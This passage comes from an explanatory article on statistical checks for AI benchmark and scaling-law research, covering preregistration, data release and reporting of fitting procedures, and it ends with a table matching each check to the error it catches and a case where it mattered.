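Preregistration also doesn't make an arbitrary choice less arbitrary. Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered analysis is still one path among many, and readers can't see what the others would have shown. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole specification curve. Forecasters could similarly publish the predicted values of every candidate curve, with the dates and the size of miss that would count against each.

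Releasing item-level data lets other people run checks that the original team didn't think of. The data should have a row for each attempt, showing the AI system, the question, its cluster and the score. Raw outputs are even better, because people can apply new metrics to them, which they can't do with pass/fail scores alone. Publishing questions can spoil a test if the questions end up in training data, but researchers can release the scores without the questions. METR keeps most of its tasks private, yet its public results were detailed enough for Nguyen and Fithian to refit every horizon.

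Missing details can make a replication impossible to interpret. When Li and colleagues fitted the formula from Kaplan's scaling study to several datasets, it consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan's paper gave few details of its fitting procedure. In their checklist, they ask researchers to report the formula and its assumptions, and to describe how they trained the AI systems, collected the scores, and fitted the curve, including the optimizer's starting points.

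### Which check catches which error

| Check | Error it catches | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same outputs another way | A metric creates a jump or a difference | GPT-3's jump in arithmetic disappeared under token edit distance |
| Run every defensible specification | The result depends on an arbitrary choice | Only 7 of 120 specifications gave a significant link between fertility and religiosity |
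| Fit data with a known answer | The method is biased or finds effects in noise | Parabolas misplaced the best model size even in noiseless data |
| Predict held-out groups | The curve follows noise or has the wrong shape | A shared slope predicted unseen task families better than METR's separate slopes |
| Predict later results | The trend fits the past but not the future | Horizons soon passed the ceiling implied by an S-curve |
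| Resample related results together | Confidence intervals are too narrow | Kotawala found 6 of 9 neighboring ranks unresolved on MMLU-Pro, up from 4 |
| Remove influential results | A few data points decide the conclusion | Two of 57,477 votes decided first place on Chatbot Arena |
| Fix the analysis and release the data | Analysts choose after seeing the results, or nobody can check their work | Epoch AI had to rebuild the Chinchilla data from a chart to find the fitting error |
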